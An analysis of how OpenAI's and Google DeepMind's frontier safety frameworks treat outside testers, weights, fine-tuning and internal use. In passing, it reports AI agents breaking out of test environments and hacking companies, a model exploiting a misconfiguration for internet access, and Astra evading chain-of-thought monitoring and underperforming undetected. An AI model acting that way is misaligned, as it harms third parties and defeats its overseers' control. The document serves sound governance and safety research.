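The rule is stricter at Critical because a Critical model could be dangerous before it has any users. A High model makes existing kinds of attack easier, so the main worry is a malicious user or a thief, and filters can wait until release if security prevents theft in the meantime. A Critical model could make an unprecedented kind of attack possible. OpenAI mentions hacking of its own infrastructure among the possible results of Critical cyber ability, and it wants its approach to withstand both malicious insiders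 and a misaligned model.

The framework doesn't specify the safeguards for Critical. In all three categories, it requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it had no Critical models and expected to update the framework before it had one.

Before release, OpenAI's framework doesn't prevent it from giving a tester a High model without misuse safeguards, as long as the security controls are in place. OpenAI doesn't say whether sharing a model with a tester counts as external deployment. At Critical, any arrangement with a tester has to meet a standard that the framework doesn't define, and for outsiders that gap matters as much as the halt.

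### Three openings for outsiders

The framework's strongest wording is in its passage on third-party evaluation. If OpenAI decides that a deployment warrants deeper testing of a tracked ability, then "when available and feasible" it "will work with third-parties to independently evaluate models". That decision might follow from the internal report on a model's capabilities, so outsiders typically come in after the company has run its own tests.

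Under its framework, OpenAI will work with third parties to stress-test safeguards only if it deems outside testing warranted and "if high quality third-party testing is available". It "may seek this out in particular" for models over a High threshold.

OpenAI's framework makes independent expert opinion optional. Its Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI leaders that reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, "may opt to get independent expert opinion" on that evidence.

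None of the three passages becomes mandatory at High, and none mentions Critical. OpenAI also doesn't specify how deep testers' access should be, how long it should last or whether testers may publish. A company could comply with these passages while giving evaluators less than Charnock and colleagues' lowest access level, or no access at all.

Even invited outsiders only contribute evidence. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a deputy decides. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without consulting the group. The board can reverse a decision, but the framework gives outside evaluators no right to complain to the board.

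The conditions have some merit. Few organisations can test a frontier model for bioweapons risk or run large hacking evaluations, and OpenAI wanted a process that could keep up with frequent releases. If outside testing were compulsory, one overbooked evaluator could hold up a launch. This argument is weaker at Critical, where OpenAI says that models "present severe dangers" and already plans to halt development until it has specified safeguards. Compulsory outside testing would probably add little to that delay.

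According to the forum critique, OpenAI generally doesn't specify how much assurance its safeguards must provide, and the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Without a definition of "sufficiently", an outside tester who breaks a safeguard still cannot show that OpenAI has broken its policy.

OpenAI also promises to publish information about major deployments, including the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for deploying. For models beyond High, it promises to include information on safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. Anthropic's policy makes heavy redaction one of the conditions that trigger an outside review, but OpenAI's does not.

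### Security controls and trusted access

At High, the framework requires one kind of outside check, independent security audits, which OpenAI lists among the practices it "will require". External auditors must regularly check the company's controls against recognised standards, and OpenAI must publish a summary of the findings. The audits cover how well the company protects its systems, not the model itself.

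The other controls limit access to systems and data by job function and need to know. Staff must use managed devices and multi-factor authentication. OpenAI logs and reviews their access, and may require extra approvals for the most sensitive models. It says these practices are meant to protect against internal and external adversaries, but names none of RAND's security levels, so a reader can't tell whether the controls should withstand a criminal gang or a state intelligence service.

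OpenAI's framework has no clause giving outside researchers access to weights, and its rule based on job function is hard to apply to people who don't work at the company. OpenAI could give a visiting researcher a role or provide a protected tool, but the framework doesn't require either.

An appendix to the framework leaves more room for outside access. It lets OpenAI show that its misuse safeguards are sufficient by arguing that users can't extract dangerous help, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that the people with access won't misuse the model. OpenAI calls this last argument "trust-based access". Its examples include identity checks, usage rules written for particular customers, and conditions that vary by user, such as rate limits, fine-tuning and the release of weights.

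Like Anthropic's old criterion for trusted users, trust-based access permits exceptions without promising them to anyone. OpenAI is unusual in naming fine-tuning and weights as things it might grant selectively. However, it warns that the appendix is illustrative, and the examples cover only the High standard. Enabling fine-tuning or releasing weights can also trigger a new assessment if the existing reports no longer fit the conditions. A university group asking to fine-tune a High model might therefore be asking OpenAI to repeat part of its safety review.

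Like outside researchers, OpenAI needs a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds to estimate what a determined attacker could extract. This may mean training a separate model. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since better methods could bring out more. Both points favour outside testing, because the low-refusal version often exists already and a second team might find abilities that the first one missed.

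OpenAI could also loosen its requirements in a category if another developer released a High or Critical system there without comparable safeguards. It would first have to rigorously confirm the release, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the adjustment. It would also have to keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Researchers might gain easier access this way, but only because the same capability was already more widely available.

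### What the Frontier Governance Framework adds

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's Code of Practice. It doesn't replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described as "the foundation" of its approach when releasing the new document.

The new framework lowers the bar for the harms it covers to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. It adds harmful manipulation and loss of control, although OpenAI describes most of its tiers for these two risks as exploratory. In cybersecurity and biology, its Tier 2 and Tier 3 largely repeat the definitions of High and Critical.

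It gives outsiders more information. OpenAI commits to writing a Safety and Security Model Report for each covered model and to considering every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. OpenAI must also record material changes to the document, and the reasons for them, in a changelog published within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework has no such deadline, which helps explain how OpenAI could announce a rewrite in August and leave outsiders waiting for the text.

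On access to models, however, the new document is weaker than the old one. OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from external experts, which may include independent evaluators and stress tests for models approaching or reaching a new tier. The older document at least uses "will" to commit OpenAI once its conditions hold. The new one makes everything optional, even though it was written to satisfy a European code that calls for appropriate access for evaluators.

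The provisions on weights are more specific. They mention encryption, approval by several people and detailed logs, and they limit interface access to the parameters of unreleased models to "authorized personnel". OpenAI includes contractors among the personnel it screens and trains, so an assessor who signed a contract could probably qualify. An academic who wanted to remain independent of the company would find it harder to do so.

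The document covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally. It covers internal use only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It would not cover an internal model that raised concerns about biological weapons, though the Preparedness Framework would still apply.

### The terms for testers

Neither framework sets the terms for testers. Those terms are in contracts, which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes and partly reproduces. By default, testers get models that OpenAI intends to release. When a test needs helpful-only versions or confidential information, OpenAI provides them but requires strict security measures. Some assessors of GPT-5 tested it with and without its safeguards, and several saw its chain of thought.

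Testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay all testers, though some decline, and payment doesn't depend on the result. OpenAI has approved public reports by METR and Apollo Research, among others. Outsiders can't see how often it has asked for changes or refused approval.

One contract excerpt treats the outputs of "non-public models" as confidential, including a tester's own findings from them, and defines such a model as any version that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date. Once OpenAI releases a model, results from the released version stop being confidential under that definition, though the tester must still submit the paper for approval. This matters above the thresholds because OpenAI never releases helpful-only versions, so the results that best measure a model's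 dangerous abilities stay confidential for longest.

The terms in another excerpt are more generous. They end most confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, and lift restrictions on noncommercial research based on the generally available version. But two years is a long time in this field. Anthropic has also wanted control over publication, and had a veto over METR's review.

Some outsiders review a company's experiments without running their own. Before releasing the open-weight model gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to test whether an attacker could raise it to High in biology or cybersecurity. It asked outside assessors to examine its methods and results over several weeks, because few organisations outside the big laboratories had the infrastructure to repeat the work. OpenAI changed its process in response and published its reasons for rejecting some suggestions. This kind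 of review is a useful check on a company's argument, but the reviewers depended on OpenAI's own runs.

### Astra on the way to Critical

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was not involved in the break-in.

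OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The requirements included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, stronger encryption and protection of weights, and monitoring that could interrupt a risky action. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). The Preparedness Framework doesn't require OpenAI to notify a government.

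OpenAI promised to work with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" on testing Astra's abilities. It said it would give these partners "recommended security controls" before they ran higher-risk tests. It didn't publish the controls or say whether a partner that failed to adopt them would lose access. The requirements for OpenAI's own teams are the best guide to what the controls probably contain. If the controls are similar, a tester would need an isolated environment with little or no internet access, which is expensive for a small organisation and can make a realistic hacking test harder to run.

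This step is sensible, given what had just happened at Hugging Face. A model could also escape from a test run outside the company, and a tester with weak security could undo the developer's precautions. But because nobody outside can read the security recommendation, excluded researchers can't find out what they would need to qualify.

By 18 August some of Astra's training and testing met the new requirements, but OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of workloads remained paused. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work to the new environments. It had also stopped reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold.

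The evidence for the designation was fairly strong. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 severe flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, that had become public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

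On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It started the rollout two days later, at first limiting the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the company admitted the limits would also prevent some legitimate defensive work.

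### Did OpenAI halt development?

On 18 August, OpenAI's position was that Astra "may" meet the Critical threshold. Some accounts nonetheless treat the August pause as an application of the framework's halt clause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had determined Astra to be Critical and that its framework committed it to pausing at that threshold. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* had already distinguished a possible Critical rating from a confirmed one, describing the 7 August announcement as preliminary.

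The distinction matters because the halt clause depends on the threshold. OpenAI restarted its large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, before it designated Astra Critical. It made that designation on the same day that it declared the safeguards sufficient, so Astra's development was never officially halted while Astra was officially Critical. OpenAI did hold back some smaller experimental runs after the designation.

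This can be read in OpenAI's favour, because it acted on a suspicion more than three weeks before it reached a formal finding, and it accepted costs and delays. It also applied a separate sentence of the framework that requires extra safeguards for models forecast to reach Critical. But the clause calls for a halt only until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, and OpenAI decides both when a model is Critical and what the standard is. It can therefore avoid the halt by completing the standard before making the finding.

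The closest OpenAI has come to publishing a Critical standard is a passage in its September announcement. Under it, safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from developing or carrying out the most serious attacks, and must rapidly detect and contain harmful actions by a misaligned model. OpenAI didn't attach figures to either requirement, and it didn't add them to the framework before Astra reached the threshold, though it had expected to in 2025.

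It published supporting test results. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, run without production safeguards, Sol tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions in a later change log entry that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

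OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives another reason for caution about the company's tests of its own models. It reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to audit alignment beyond reading the chain of thought. Outsiders with white-box access could help develop them, but the framework doesn't offer that access, even for a Critical model.

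OpenAI has since given a Critical cybersecurity rating to a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the company released it to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. A Critical rating therefore doesn't rule out all outside use.

### The unpublished rewrite

OpenAI announced in August that it would "evolve" the framework so that monitoring, alignment and security worked together across training and deployment. Monitoring had been the most obvious gap. OpenAI had mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. According to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face because it had underestimated the model (reported in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules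 after the Hugging Face breach*).

Since then, OpenAI has changed its practice faster than its published policy. For models at least as capable as Sol, it now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that use tools. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI also checks a model's alignment before allowing internal use. On 20 September a model in training exploited a misconfiguration to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. The halt did not follow a finding that another model had reached Critical.

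A few days later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this documentation would become a "safety case", a comprehensive, evidence-backed argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. The company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes and described reviews at the research, internal deployment and external deployment stages.

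Safety cases could give outsiders more to examine than version 2 does, because a written argument can be challenged step by step, but only if outsiders can read them. OpenAI said in its August announcement that it intends to "involve external organizations" as its approach develops, but it did not specify their role or the threshold at which they would be involved.

Around the start of December, OpenAI also called on leading developers to agree on common limits. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports a proposal for developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold, starting with proof that they can monitor their systems well enough. Version 2's requirements apply to models that have reached a threshold or look likely to, so the proposal would require proof earlier. So far, OpenAI has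 suggested this to competitors but hasn't added it to its published framework.

OpenAI has taken one step towards involving others, as it said it intended to. In November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that will work with its internal systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the arrangement to a voluntary accord it had signed at the White House. The access depends on agreements with those four organisations, and the Preparedness Framework does not require OpenAI to renew it.

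## What does Google DeepMind's framework leave open at a critical capability level?

Google's framework promises outsiders less than Anthropic's or OpenAI's. No critical capability level (CCL) triggers outside testing, and Google decides each time whether outsiders take part. The framework also forbids little, and would even allow Google to publish the weights of a model above a CCL if Google judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

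The latest version of the framework appears to be 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. It was the newest on Google DeepMind's list in July, and Google's October report on Gemini 4 Argon still used the tracked capability levels (TCLs) that version 3.1 introduced.

### Critical, tracked and alert levels

Google has regrouped the dangers its framework covers several times. Version 1.0, from May 2024, covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies (*Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*). By February 2025 the framework also covered deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developer's aims (AGORA, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*). Announcing version 3.0 that September, Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its critical capability levels to identify the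 threats that warrant the most rigorous governance. Version 3.1 combined misalignment and machine-learning research into one area.

Google now has five CCLs and recommends a security level for each, based on RAND's scale.

| CCL | A model reaches it when | Security | Google's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | It helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | SL2+ | The people it would help most are unlikely to be able to steal the weights |
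| Cyber | It helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | SL2+ | Automated defence could limit the damage, so stricter security isn't worth its cost |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | It can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | SL2+ | The harm would come more slowly, and society could defend itself |
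| Machine-learning acceleration | Its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | SL3 | A thief could build stronger models with it, though the weights are worth less without Google's workflows |
| Machine-learning automation | It can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | SL4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon have far more dangerous models |

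Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that greatly assists cyberattacks. It still recommends only SL2+, a security level it designed to protect against insiders and non-state groups.

The two TCLs sit below the CCLs and cover significant rather than severe harm. One concerns weapons, and the other concerns stealth and situational awareness, the ability that most worries researchers who study loss of control. A model reaches the second when it can understand its surroundings and evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Unlike a CCL, a TCL has no recommended security level or alert threshold, and Google doesn't require a safety case for it.

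### The response, step by step

Google runs a critical capability assessment before it first releases a new model outside the company. It repeats the assessment for later versions only if it finds a material gain in ability that could undermine its earlier case for accepting the risks.

If a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical capability level (CCL), involving internal and external experts "as needed", and draws up a response plan. Most plans add safeguards. A plan may also move the alert threshold if Google considers the risks acceptable and the model still far from the CCL.

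When a model reaches a critical capability level, Google has to protect its weights at the recommended level or "otherwise assess" that its security is adequate. It could judge its security adequate because the protection matches that of other models with similar ability. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis by frontierrisk, describes the update as committing Google to a higher standard for misuse. "Committing" seems too strong, since Google recommends the level to the whole industry and allows itself to accept less. Google does add that its actual security may often exceed the recommendations.

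Google then puts deployment safeguards in place and assesses the remaining risk. It may consider how well the safeguards resist attack, how widely it plans to release the model, and how often people have misused similar models. It may also consider whether a competitor already offers an equally capable model with weaker protections. OpenAI has to announce publicly when it loosens its requirements because of a competitor. Google treats a competitor's model as one factor among several, so outsiders might never learn that it affected the decision.

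For a model at a CCL, Google adds a safety case to this assessment. An "appropriate governance function" must then find the remaining risk acceptable before any external deployment, which for Google includes a private release to a few organisations as well as general availability. Google doesn't promise to publish the safety case or to let anybody outside the company assess it.

The best opening for researchers is a footnote that lets Google skip the capability assessment for "low-risk external deployments", such as a release to a small number of trusted testers, if the governance function accepts the remaining risk. This applies even to a model that has reached a critical capability level, though Google still needs a safety case. The text doesn't limit these releases to customers or security firms, so a university group could qualify. Google also recognises that a small, private deployment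 may pose much less risk than a public one, which helps researchers who want to study the model under controlled conditions. But like Anthropic's old clause on trusted users, the footnote allows the company to grant access without requiring it to.

### Which steps cover internal use

At the critical capability levels for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, the framework sets no deployment conditions on use by Google's own staff. Google needs approval only for external release, and can keep using and training the model internally as long as the model's security is adequate. Google reasons that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by insiders.

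Google defines an internal deployment as one restricted to its employees, so giving a visiting evaluator access presumably counts as an external deployment. The evaluator would then need an approval that a Google engineer could do without when using a model above the cyber critical capability level.

For machine-learning research and misalignment, the approval step also covers "high-risk internal deployments". Google defines these by purpose, not size, as uses that could enable a severe threat, such as building internal security infrastructure or automating AI research. A single team's use of a model to run AI experiments might count, while thousands of employees using one to summarise documents probably wouldn't.

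At either machine-learning CCL, the governance function must accept a safety case before high-risk internal use begins. At the stealth TCL, the governance function must still accept the remaining risk, but without a safety case, and Google promises to repeat the assessment periodically. If internal use looks too risky, Google will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's chain of thought. None of these measures stops training, and the framework has no equivalent of OpenAI's halt on development at Critical.

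A model reaches the acceleration CCL only once its use has already "substantially" sped up AI progress, so Google could use a model to automate research for months before the CCL's stricter conditions applied. The alert threshold should give some warning. Google doesn't say how large a speed-up counts as substantial, whereas Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the pace and OpenAI's Critical level is a fivefold speed-up.

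### "Where required or appropriate"

Google lists involving external parties "where required or appropriate" as one of the core components of its framework. "Required" presumably refers to laws or contracts, because the framework doesn't require outside involvement at any stage. "Appropriate" leaves the decision to Google. Similar wording recurs throughout the document. Google takes external evaluations into account "as appropriate" and "may engage" governments and other outside bodies.

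Google's firmest promise about information is to governments. If a model reaches a CCL and poses "an unmitigated and material risk" to public safety, Google "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities, which may include test results and plans for safeguards. This condition will probably rarely be met, because Google intends to reduce the risk before it releases such a model. Google "may also consider" informing other organisations.

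The framework doesn't identify the governance function that makes these decisions. Its one-paragraph section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. Anthropic names a Responsible Scaling Officer and OpenAI a Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders at least know whose judgement they are disputing.

Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, reports that 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, were to move in September from Google DeepMind to the unit responsible for public policy and government relations. The move might make them more independent of the teams whose models they judge. But their new unit represents Google's interests to officials, so it doesn't seem well suited to people who may need to report bad news.

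Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, wants the industry to go further than his company's framework does. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* reports that he proposed a US-led body to review frontier models up to 30 days before release. The body would test for cyber and biological threats and for attempts by AI agents to bypass their safeguards. Developers would take part voluntarily at first, though Hassabis suggested the review could later become mandatory. Google could adopt part of this on its own by requiring outside testing before releasing a model that reaches a critical capability level, but version 3.1 of its framework doesn't.

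### What outsiders have tested

Google was fairly open about its arrangements with outside testers in 2024. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it gave outside groups black-box access to a pre-release version for several weeks, through a chat interface and an API. They could turn the safety filters down or off, which gave them less access than a helpful-only version would have but let them test the model with one layer of safeguards reduced or removed. The groups regularly presented their work to Google's teams and received feedback on what to test next.

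Google disclosed less about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which met its cyber alert threshold in 2025. Fortune (2025) asked whether the UK or US government institute had evaluated the model, and Google's spokesperson didn't answer. Google had given earlier Gemini generations to the UK institute, and had signed commitments at the Seoul AI summit that included public transparency.

The model card did not mention outside testing when it came out on 16 April 2025, according to PauseAI's *Open Letter Background Information*. Twelve days later, Google added a reference to "third party external testers" but didn't identify them. PauseAI campaigns against the race to build frontier AI, so it is not a neutral source, though its dates are easy to check.

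The same complaint came up with Gemini 3. A commenter on thezvi's blog objected that Google didn't name the testing institutions, and argued that known testers could have confirmed the basic facts on release day even if their full reports took longer. Some testers may prefer to stay anonymous, but readers then have to trust Google's judgement of the testers as well as its account of their findings.

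Google published far more about Argon. Its safety report runs to 217 pages, compared with 14 for the model card, thezvi notes, and adds new assessments of research automation, loss of control and the model's alignment. Google explained that the growing risks call for more transparency. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on the day of the general release, also presented Google's approach to Argon's safety and security. thezvi approves of the report's length but found it frustrating, because he often couldn't tell what a score meant and thought Google had picked comparisons that flattered Argon.

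In Google's report, the chapters on weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation each have a section on independent external testing, but the assessment of the machine-learning CCLs and the stealth TCL does not. Outsiders may still have examined these risks, but stealth was one of the areas where Google couldn't rule out that Argon was approaching a threshold.

Outsiders would also struggle to check the machine-learning CCLs without Google's help. Google assesses these partly from its own records of how fast its research is progressing, since it doesn't expect anyone else to put much more effort into such research than it does. Using such evidence, it concluded that AI was automating some components of the work but not significantly accelerating it end to end. This is probably the best evidence available, but only Google holds it. METR was able to dispute Anthropic's conclusion on the same question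 because Anthropic had shown it private figures.

Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced on 12 October that the government's AI Security Institute was evaluating Argon, as The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports. Google opened the model to the general public the next day. The institute may have started earlier, since it gets models before deployment under voluntary agreements. If it had only just begun, it could hardly have influenced the release.

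The institute's access also depends on the US government. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until US testers had finished. In The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan describes weeks of work with the US government and the developers to "retain access" for the institute. So a developer willing to share its model may still be unable to promise early access to testers abroad.

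### Why Google held Argon back

On 30 September, Google released Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts in its Fairwind Program, a scheme for governments and trusted partners. About two weeks later, it released the model worldwide to developers, businesses and subscribers, according to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race*.

The framework's cyber CCL doesn't by itself explain the restriction. Google had found only that Argon might be approaching the CCL, and read literally, the framework doesn't require a safety case for such a model. Even when a model reaches a CCL, the framework doesn't prescribe a staged release, although a smaller release makes it easier to show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

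Google's earlier practice also counts against this explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the cyber alert threshold, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* lists seven distribution channels for it, including the public app and API.

Google said it restricted access to the model out of caution about hackers. Its chief AI architect, Koray Kavukcuoglu, wrote that releasing such capabilities safely "requires a phased approach", according to The Standard's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Google planned to collect feedback from early testers and improve the guardrails before opening the model to everyone.

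Politics probably mattered too. In June, the US government had briefly forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, and the Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon* suggests that Google wanted to avoid a similar dispute. Google had also been embarrassed in September, when, according to Engadget, the Wall Street Journal reported that Gemini models had escaped a test environment and hacked three companies.

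Google seems to have chosen this restriction voluntarily because of the same cyber abilities that the CCL is meant to measure. It did the same at the end of October with Gemini 4 Carbon, which is stronger at cyber tasks. Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier* reports that selected security experts were to get Carbon first, followed gradually by more of Fairwind's 650 partners. Restricting access this way can help defenders, but version 3.1 doesn't require Google to keep doing it, and it helps researchers who want to study the model only if Google admits them.

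### The three frameworks compared

Government testing rests on agreements rather than on the frameworks. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its arrangements with both institutes as voluntary, as Narayan does for the British side. Voluntary testing can still find serious problems, such as the two new vulnerabilities that the US centre discovered in ChatGPT agent and built into an attack that succeeded about half the time. The table omits these arrangements because it covers only what the framework texts provide.

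| | Anthropic, version 3.4 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google, version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can outside researchers hold the weights? | No clause provides for it | No clause provides for it, but an appendix mentions releasing weights under conditions | No clause provides for it, but Google may release weights openly if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks |
| Can outsiders fine-tune the model? | No rule | Possible as "trust-based access"; may trigger a new assessment | No rule |
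| Do the protections cover internal use? | Partly: risk reports include internal models that pose significantly greater risks | Yes, before large-scale use at High in cyber, and during development at Critical | Only for high-risk uses, at the machine-learning and stealth levels |
| Is outside testing guaranteed? | No; outside review of some redacted reports, without access to the model | No; OpenAI decides whether to seek it, though security audits are compulsory at High | No; external parties take part "where required or appropriate" |

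## Can outsiders still fine-tune a model above a threshold or study its weights?

Researchers without an agreement can still fine-tune some of the three companies' models, but hardly any above a capability threshold. None of the companies offers them the weights of such a model or lets them see its internals.

### Why these forms of access close first

A model's refusals are stored in the same weights as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry, so anyone with a copy of the weights can train the refusals away, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) justifies tighter security on the grounds that access to the weights "allows removal of most safeguards".

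Fine-tuning on the company's own servers is less risky than releasing the weights. The customer sends training data, and the company trains a private version without sharing its weights. The company can later delete that version or put a classifier in front of it. But the tuned model may refuse less often than the one the company tested, leaving the classifier to stop dangerous answers on its own.

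Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals by accident. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues removed the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful training examples, for less than 20 cents. They found that ordinary, harmless data sets also weakened refusals, though less. Screening customers' data for dangerous material would not catch those harmless sets, so a company also has to test the tuned model, as Anthropic once committed to do under its ASL-2 rules.

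Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator who can fine-tune a model and probe its classifier guards learns how to get past them, and that this knowledge would help an attacker if it leaked. They add that an evaluator may work for several developers and unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

### Which models customers can fine-tune

Anthropic's only public fine-tuning offer is for an old model. Customers have been able to tune Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, through Amazon's Bedrock service (Anthropic, *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, 2024). Amazon made this fine-tuning generally available in November 2024 and called it the only fully managed way to tune a Claude model (AWS, *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock*, 2024). According to AWS, the customer supplies labelled examples, and Bedrock trains a separate copy of the model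 that only that customer can use.

Customers appear to be unable to fine-tune the larger Claude models, unlike Claude 3 Haiku. CallSphere (2026) says that customers cannot tune Sonnet or Opus, and that Bedrock was still the only route to fine-tuning in May. CallSphere is a software vendor with no authority over Anthropic's policy, so its account deserves limited weight. Claude 3 Haiku came out more than a year before Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections.

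OpenAI is closing its self-service fine-tuning. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027, and can use their fine-tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models.

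The choice of models was already narrow. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a commenter complained that customers could tune only the GPT-4.1 models with supervised training and only o4-mini with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* explains that in reinforcement fine-tuning the customer writes a grader, the platform samples several answers to each prompt, and training shifts the model towards the answers the grader scores highest.

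OpenAI had found that o4-mini did not reach High in any category, and GPT-4.1 came out before the company's first High model, so the Preparedness Framework did not require OpenAI to end fine-tuning for these models. OpenAI's notice does not include a reason for ending it. The company shut down o4-mini and its fine-tuned versions on 23 October.

The closest thing to an exception is at Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. Microsoft lists reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 as a private preview and warns that a given subscription might not include it. OpenAI treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry in its August 2025 system card, so selected customers have been able to tune at least one model above a threshold. That access may not last, because OpenAI is removing the same version from its own API on 11 December 2026.

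Google offers the most fine-tuning access. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised fine-tuning became generally available on 19 October for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 3.5 Flash Lite and 3.1 Flash Lite, and on 20 November for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Reinforcement fine-tuning has also been in preview since September, and customers can write the reward function in Python or have another model assign the reward.

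Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) concludes that this smaller model is unlikely to reach any tracked or critical capability level, because its predecessor reached none and it shows no meaningful new abilities in those areas. The long feature lists released with the Gemini 4 models (Argon, Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) did not include fine-tuning.

Google may only be delaying tuning for Gemini 4. Customers could tune Gemini 3.8 Flash eleven weeks after it became generally available on 2 September, and Argon became generally available only on 13 October. Google hasn't said it will keep Gemini 4 closed to tuning, and its framework doesn't require it to.

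The screening is hard to see from outside. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* describes a process in which the customer picks a base model, uploads a file of examples (Google suggests at least 100 to 500) and starts the tuning job without waiting for approval, although Google may well run automatic checks. Customers also choose the size of the adapter, a small set of extra numbers trained alongside the original model, whose own weights stay fixed.

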